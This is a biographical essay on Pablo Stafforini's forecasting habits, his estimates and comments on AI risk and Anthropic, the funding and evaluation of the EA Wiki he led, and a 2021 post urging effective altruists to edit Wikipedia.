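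In 2020, when he ranked 14th on Metaculus, Stafforini described his own forecasting method to Jungwon, who wanted to know how software could help forecasters. He compared it to "blitz chess", since he answered five to ten questions a day and spent only a few minutes on each. He looked for a base rate, checked whether other users had posted data or models, and often adopted the community's forecast almost unchanged. He also kept dated notes of his reasons to reread when he learned the answer, but admitted that he had no systematic way of reviewing his past forecasts.

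He often used Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event by adding one to the number of times it has happened and dividing by two more than the number of chances it had. If a festival has taken place in each of the past eight years, the chance that it takes place next year is 9/10. The rule is much less helpful for AI catastrophe, because the estimate depends heavily on the starting year. In 2022, counting from the field's founding conference in 1956 gave 66 years without a catastrophe, and so a 1/68 chance of one the following year, or about 1.5%. Counting from the rise of deep learning in 2012 gave 1/12, or about 8%.

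With no useful base rate, people have to rely on arguments and on the judgement of whoever makes them. It therefore makes sense to ask how good that judgement has been, though a good record on questions that resolve within months is weak evidence of good judgement about events decades away.

Stafforini does not object to deference itself. When a reader of the interview worried that a site full of people copying the crowd would produce no new information, he replied that knowing when others are more reliable than you is an important skill. If Metaculus wanted independent opinions, he said, it could change its scoring so that anyone who copied the community earned nothing. On Garfinkel's account, those who deferred to Yudkowsky had failed at this skill because they had not checked how reliable he was.

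### Races and hard tradeoffs

Stafforini discussed Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project, in a reply to a forum post on how scientists can speed up a dangerous technology by wrongly believing that they are in a race. Many scientists at Los Alamos had joined to build the atomic bomb before Germany did. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had given up, and Rotblat asked to leave. Stafforini stressed that Rotblat's colleagues had the same information and that very few of them left. He concluded that people who have invested heavily in a race become much less likely to stop, even after seeing good evidence that there is no race.

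The best objection is that the other scientists may have had new reasons to stay. The United States was still at war with Japan, and someone who joined because of Germany could reasonably have hoped the bomb would shorten that war. Staying would then show a change of purpose rather than a failure to respond to evidence. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because AI companies have real competitors. But a company that joined the race to keep a less careful rival from winning could still find it hard to leave if that reason disappeared.

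But he has also defended Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He complained that whatever Anthropic does, people find something negative to say, and that its critics often ignore "the hard tradeoffs they face". He then told another user that he too opposed mass surveillance, whether or not its targets were American. The exchange probably dates from 2026 and concerns Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

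He has a fair point about some criticism. If people would condemn a company whichever option it chose, their condemnation is little evidence of which option was better. But critics can reply that Anthropic took on these tradeoffs when it chose to build frontier AI and work with the military. A limit that protects only Americans leaves out about 96% of the world's population, and people who object to that may have considered the tradeoff and disagreed with the company. Stafforini's point about Rotblat also supports the critics, because it gives outsiders a reason to keep asking whether a company in a race should still be in it. Anthropic had said, in a statement summarised in *Future Matters* #8, that if making powerful AI safe proved effectively impossible, it would want to notice and slow down.

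### Does he give odds of his own?

In November 2020 Stafforini linked to *AGI Predictions* (2020), a LessWrong post where readers could record how likely they thought it was that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe, that it would do so if alignment researchers did no further work, and that deep learning would lead to AGI without major new insights. The answers varied widely. One reader gave an 85% chance of catastrophe and wondered why everyone else was so optimistic, while another gave 40%.

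His comment there was about consistency. Four of the questions were linked, because the overall chance of catastrophe has to equal a weighted average of the chance if economic growth speeds up gradually and the chance if it doesn't. One reader's intuition for the last of the four was 41%, but he entered 47.6% because his other three answers implied it. Stafforini thought the reader should adjust all four answers until they were consistent and as intuitive as possible, since the order of the questions was arbitrary. This is good advice for forecasters, but it doesn't show what Stafforini himself would have answered.

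Stafforini contributed to a set of AI forecasts in 2022. Samotsvety (2022) lists him among the 11 members who took part, but gives only their combined answers and the range.

| Question | All 11 | Five who were not highly engaged in EA before joining | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes first | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
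| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

Eli Lifland, who ran the survey, dropped the highest and lowest answers to each question and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. For example, forecasts of 10% and 50% have odds of 1/9 and 1, and the geometric mean of those odds is 1/3, a probability of 25%.

Stafforini's estimate of the chance of takeover could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 91.5%. He had been in effective altruism since it began, so he was presumably not among the five in the middle column, who gave lower odds of catastrophe. This isn't enough to work out his estimate.

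*Future Matters* reported these forecasts in issue #5 and disclosed that one of its editors belonged to the group. One of the editors divided 25% by 38% and concluded that takeover made up about two-thirds of AI risk. This was a mistake because the 38% assumed that AGI had arrived, while the 25% did not. Lifland pointed out that the group gave transformative AI an 81% chance of arriving by 2100, so the chance of takeover if it did arrive was 25/81, or 31%. That made takeover about 82% of the risk, and the editors corrected the issue.

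Samotsvety members discussed and revised the group's AGI timelines in January 2023, at Epoch's request. They gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, though their definition may have differed from the 2022 survey's. In a later exercise (Samotsvety 2024), one unnamed forecaster put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at about 40%. Neither figure can be treated as Stafforini's without evidence that he took part.

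Stafforini does not appear to have published a probability of AI catastrophe or a date for AGI under his own name. In 2015 he estimated a 20% chance of extinction this century, but he did not separate AI from other causes. His job at Epoch AI is not evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is.

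## What did he contribute to the effective altruism wiki and to Wikipedia?

In early 2021, Stafforini told a sceptic on the EA Forum that he had been a Wikipedia editor for 17 years, though active only at times. Shortly before starting the EA Wiki, he had spent a few months trying to cover effective altruism on Wikipedia, but was disappointed with the outcome.

His main complaint was about notability, Wikipedia's requirement that a subject have coverage in reliable independent sources to get its own article. Longtermists often discuss the "hinge of history" and "patient philanthropy" (investing money now to give more later), but he said both definitely failed this test. He thought an encyclopedia for a narrower audience should have looser standards.

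The sceptic, who posted anonymously, saw the notability rule mostly as a benefit, arguing that entries on subjects outsiders have already covered are less likely to go stale, and that a movement that wants its ideas to spread has to convince outsiders anyway. After Stafforini described his experience, the sceptic conceded that notability was a bigger obstacle than it had seemed. Stafforini conceded in turn that working full time on Wikipedia's coverage of effective altruism would be one of the most useful things a suitable person could do. His only objection was that Wikipedia could not hold a comprehensive encyclopedia of the movement.

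### The trouble with small wikis

The sceptic's other objection was that specialist wikis decay. The sceptic's former employer had an internal wiki that was immensely valuable but very hard to maintain, and it stayed useful only when maintaining it was part of people's jobs. Aaron Gertler, who worked on the EA Wiki for the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied that a company's wiki goes out of date whenever a password or a menu changes, while an article on wild animal suffering rarely becomes false overnight. He guessed that volunteers could keep the wiki alive with 15–20 hours of work a month. For it to flourish, he imagined 500 articles each getting three hours of work a year, or 125 hours a month in total.

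Max Daniel, who assessed Stafforini's second grant for the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, listed EA Concepts (which Stafforini had managed), PriorityWiki, the LessWrong Wiki and Arbital as similar projects that had delivered limited value at best. Daniel still recommended the grant, citing Stafforini's knowledge of the movement and his writing, but would have liked an explicit case for why this attempt would go differently.

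Earlier projects had their own websites, which people had to remember to visit. The EA Wiki is on the forum itself, and its entries also serve as the labels that users attach to posts, an arrangement copied from LessWrong, so readers come across them while using the forum for other reasons.

Under the EA Wiki's style guide, an entry on existential risk has the singular title "existential risk", and its first sentence defines the term and repeats it in bold. A short summary follows, then more detailed sections. If researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause such a catastrophe, the writer has to set out each view and the evidence for it without taking sides. Footnotes give the sources, links in the main text lead only to other entries, and a list at the end gives the most closely related ones. A reader who clicks the "existential risk" label on a forum post sees the entry and every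 other post with that label.

Stafforini began with about 150 "stubs", entries of one sentence each, and planned to expand them over the following months.

### Sempere's evaluation

At the end of 2021 Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, evaluated the EA Wiki. Stafforini and Daniel commissioned the evaluation and read it before publication, and the Infrastructure Fund paid for it. This made it less independent than an outside audit, but Sempere started with a sceptical to negative impression of the wiki and published several unwelcome findings. He looked at costs, word counts, web traffic and the number of edits each volunteer had made, but had no direct measure of whether the wiki had done any good.

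The two grants came to $51,200. By September 2021 the wiki had about 115,000 words, of which Stafforini had written 65,000 and volunteers 18,000. The other 32,000 came from EA Concepts. The grants therefore paid for 83,000 new words at about $0.62 each, or $0.79 if only Stafforini's words count. Sempere considered this similar to or lower than commercial rates for comparable writing.

These counts are rough. When Daniel recommended the second grant, he credited Stafforini with 80,000 words in six months, more than the 65,000 in the later count. Some of the imported words may also be Stafforini's, since he was a main author of EA Concepts.

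Readership was harder to judge. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported 65,000 views and 1,800 hours of reading in the year to October 2021. Stafforini worked 20–35 hours a week, or roughly 1,040–1,800 hours a year. Sempere also had Google Analytics figures of 68,627 views averaging 77 seconds each. He gave the total time as 1,016 hours, but those figures multiply to about 1,470.

| Estimate of reading time | Hours in the year | Hours of reading per hour of Stafforini's work |
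|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 1,800 | 1.0–1.7 |
| Google Analytics, multiplied out | 1,470 | 0.8–1.4 |
| Google Analytics, as Sempere stated it | 1,016 | 0.6–1.0 |

Correcting the error helps the wiki a little but doesn't change Sempere's finding. Readers spent about as long on the wiki as Stafforini did, and Sempere thought an hour of an experienced person's time was worth more than an hour of a typical reader's.

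Reading time may be the wrong measure, though. As Sempere acknowledged, Google's search page saves people a lot of time even though they spend very little on it. One commenter said he might look at an entry for 20 seconds and then spend ten minutes on an article found through it. With 65,000 views a year, each visit would have to save a reader about 100 seconds to make up for 1,800 hours of work, or five minutes if Stafforini's time was worth three times as much as the reader's. Someone looking for a half-remembered paper could easily save that much, but someone who clicked a label out of curiosity probably saved nothing.

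The clearest disappointment was how little volunteers contributed. Daniel had hoped that many students and professionals would edit in their spare time, and the forum held an "editing festival" to attract them. Sempere counted 2,142 edits by Stafforini and 734 by Michael Aird, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, which together made up about 90% of the total. The next most active person had made 49, and more than 100 participants had made none. Most of those who edited were already experienced forum users, so the festival did little to attract newcomers.

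Sempere concluded that the wiki was probably worth funding but was "not the most ambitious project" Stafforini could be doing. A commenter found this too polite and wanted him to say plainly that Stafforini's other options probably had higher expected value. Sempere also said that the wiki's achievements so far did not justify its cost, so the case for more funding rested almost entirely on future use. Relying on future use weakens the case for any project, but it is reasonable for an encyclopedia, because entries can keep saving time years after they are written.

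### Many short entries or a few long ones?

Sempere would have been more excited about in-depth articles than about more stubs. A reader of the evaluation suggested the opposite. He valued entries mainly for their lists of posts and doubted that volunteers could write balanced introductions to subjects as large as longtermism. He thought a one-line description was often enough.

Stafforini replied that he had put breadth before depth because several one-paragraph entries were worth more than a single long one. (His sentence compares five one-paragraph articles with five one-paragraph articles, an obvious slip.) He agreed that the reader's question was important, and said that whether the wiki should employ paid writers at all might depend on the answer. If people mostly want the lists, then sorting posts under the right labels was more valuable than the 65,000 words he wrote.

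Stafforini kept editing the wiki for some time after the evaluation. His forum profile later showed 4,133 contributions to topics, nearly twice the number of edits Sempere had counted.

### The 65% forecast

Stafforini knew that most such projects fail. In the 2021 discussion with the anonymous sceptic, he gave himself a chance of "something like 65%" of either working on the wiki full time for at least five more years or finding a suitable replacement.

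By the time those five years ended in 2026, Stafforini had moved to Epoch AI and was no longer active on the forum. The forecast could still have come true if a successor had taken over full time, but there is no sign of one. A 65% forecast should fail about a third of the time, so one miss is little evidence against his judgement. The sceptic had worried more about the institution than about Stafforini, reasoning that an organisation can hire another writer if it is still willing to pay for one.

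The wiki still exists, and anyone with a forum account can edit it. Its stated aim is still to build an online encyclopedia of effective altruism, but under the EA Wiki's current guide for contributors, new entries are mainly labels for forum posts. A new topic needs only a couple of sentences of explanation, but it has to be a central theme of at least three existing posts by different authors. The forum's staff check each new topic and usually turn down entries about individuals or about terms that the forum's users don't already use.

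So the wiki now has its own notability test, based on what members of the movement write about rather than on independent coverage. "Patient philanthropy" can easily pass this test, but it excludes any idea that only one person has written about. Stafforini once complained about roughly the same kind of exclusion on Wikipedia.

### The case for editing Wikipedia

Wikipedia has far more readers than the EA Wiki. A forum user reported in the winter of 2021–22 that Wikipedia's article on effective altruism averaged 310 views a day, or about 113,000 a year. The entire EA Wiki gets 65,000 a year.

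imp4rtial and Stafforini (2021), in *Wikipedia editing is important, tractable, and neglected*, urged more of the movement's members to become editors. "imp4rtial" is the forum name of Darius Meissner, and parts of the post are in his first person, such as a remark about how much he enjoys editing. He also answered most of the comments. The post is therefore better evidence of what Stafforini was willing to sign than of what he wrote.

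Their argument follows the movement's usual test of scale, tractability and neglectedness. People read Wikipedia in huge numbers and mostly trust it. Many articles on important subjects are outdated or incomplete, and anyone can fix them. Few people do, because the work is unpaid and mostly anonymous while the benefits go to everyone.

They also cited some experiments. Marit Hinnosaar and colleagues found that adding about two paragraphs and a photo to a city's page increased the nights tourists spent there by about 9% in the high season, compared with cities whose pages they didn't change. Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley found in a randomised trial that putting scientific ideas into Wikipedia led researchers to use those ideas more. The second result is more relevant to subjects like existential risk, since it concerns what experts write rather than where tourists stay.

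Meissner and Stafforini stressed that some edits are worth far more than others. In their example, one article has 1,000 times as many views as another and its subject is 10 times as important, so improving it is 10,000 times as valuable, all else being equal. But all else is rarely equal, and they noted that popular articles tend to be better already. Suppose an hour's work makes the obscure article 20% more useful to its readers and the popular one only 0.1% more useful. Improving the popular article is then only 50 times as valuable, or 25 times if the change is also half as likely to survive later editing. That still favors the popular article, but an editor who knows a neglected subject well could easily add more value by working on that instead.

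One reader pointed out that the post mostly compared editing with doing nothing, rather than with taking a course or writing a forum post. Meissner agreed. He had cut such a comparison from an earlier draft, and he expected that many people in the movement had better uses for their time.

The post compared Wikipedia with the EA Wiki and found no decisive reason to prefer either. The EA Wiki was friendlier to beginners and accepted subjects that Wikipedia would not, while Wikipedia had more readers and more authority. Stafforini was not a neutral judge, since he had been leading the EA Wiki with grant funding.

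### Rules and hostile editors

Wikipedia forbids advocacy and recruitment, and its editors must write neutrally, rely on published sources and add no analysis of their own. It strongly discourages people from writing about their employers, friends or clients, and requires paid editors to disclose that they are paid. Meissner and Stafforini told readers to respect these rules, both out of honesty and because a flattering article would probably backfire. They concluded that editing Wikipedia suited volunteers much better than paid staff, which was another reason to build a separate wiki, where a grant could openly pay for the writing.

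The longest warning in the comments almost certainly came from Vipul Naik. The commenter mentions his own "paid editing phase" and his work with Issa Rice, which both fit Naik's account in *Sponsored Wikipedia editing*. In 2015 Naik began paying a contributor $1 for every 500 views of the pages that person created that year, plus extra for articles he had requested, such as $60 for a timeline of Reddit. In 2016 he advertised for more writers on the EA Forum. He stopped in March 2017, after the scheme caused controversy among Wikipedia's editors.

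Naik thought the post was too reverent about how Wikipedia works. He warned that other editors might delete years of someone's work for poor reasons, so contributors should keep their own copies. He said that citing noble goals or page-view statistics would not help anyone who came under suspicion, because editors would take both as signs of a conflict of interest. He added that recruiting people through a forum post could lead to accusations of rigging discussions.

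Another commenter warned that a Wikipedia article can harm its subject, and gave the example of cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. He said the article dwelt on the bankruptcies of early cryonics companies, and that hostile editors kept out the fact that there had been only two or three, all decades ago. In his view, the article was misleading even though each sentence was mostly true. His strong views on cryonics are a reason for some caution about his account, but the danger is real for any small movement with determined critics.

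Naik's warning about recruitment proved accurate in at least one later case. The LessWrong post *Mech interp wiki page and why you should edit Wikipedia* encouraged readers to edit Wikipedia and discussed its article on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. By August 2025 a Wikipedia editor had cited the post on that article's discussion page, under a heading about bad sourcing and conflicts of interest.

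### "Existential risk" and the WikiProject

A forum user later complained that Wikipedia had no page called "Existential risk", a subject central to longtermism. One of the 2021 post's two authors, probably Meissner, replied that people had already tried to create one and failed. They failed partly because the article on global catastrophic risk covered the same material. This objection is more defensible than one based on notability, since two overlapping articles are harder to maintain than one. But longtermists care about the distinction between the two terms, because humanity could recover from a global catastrophe that isn't existential.

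The 2021 post was more successful in getting editors to organise. Meissner and Stafforini noted that Wikipedia had no WikiProject, or team of volunteer editors, for effective altruism, and suggested that someone start one. Within about a week, another forum user had proposed one and the first members were signing up. WikiProject Effective Altruism set out to create and improve articles, including those on subjects that many in the movement consider important, such as neglected tropical diseases. It also adopted the post's advice on which articles to prioritise.

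Twenty-two people eventually joined. They or other editors rated 232 articles within the project's scope, and judged just over half to be useful to a casual reader but with major gaps. By May 2024 the project's page carried a notice that it was believed to be inactive. The enthusiasm had faded within two and a half years, much as the sceptic had expected of the EA Wiki. The articles are more likely to last than the project, because any Wikipedia editor can maintain them.

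Stafforini's name is not on the membership list, though most members signed with usernames. Daniel cited Stafforini's many years of extensive contributions to Wikipedia when recommending the second grant. But Stafforini does not appear to have publicly linked himself to a Wikipedia account, so it is unclear from the available record which articles he wrote or how much of his text survives.
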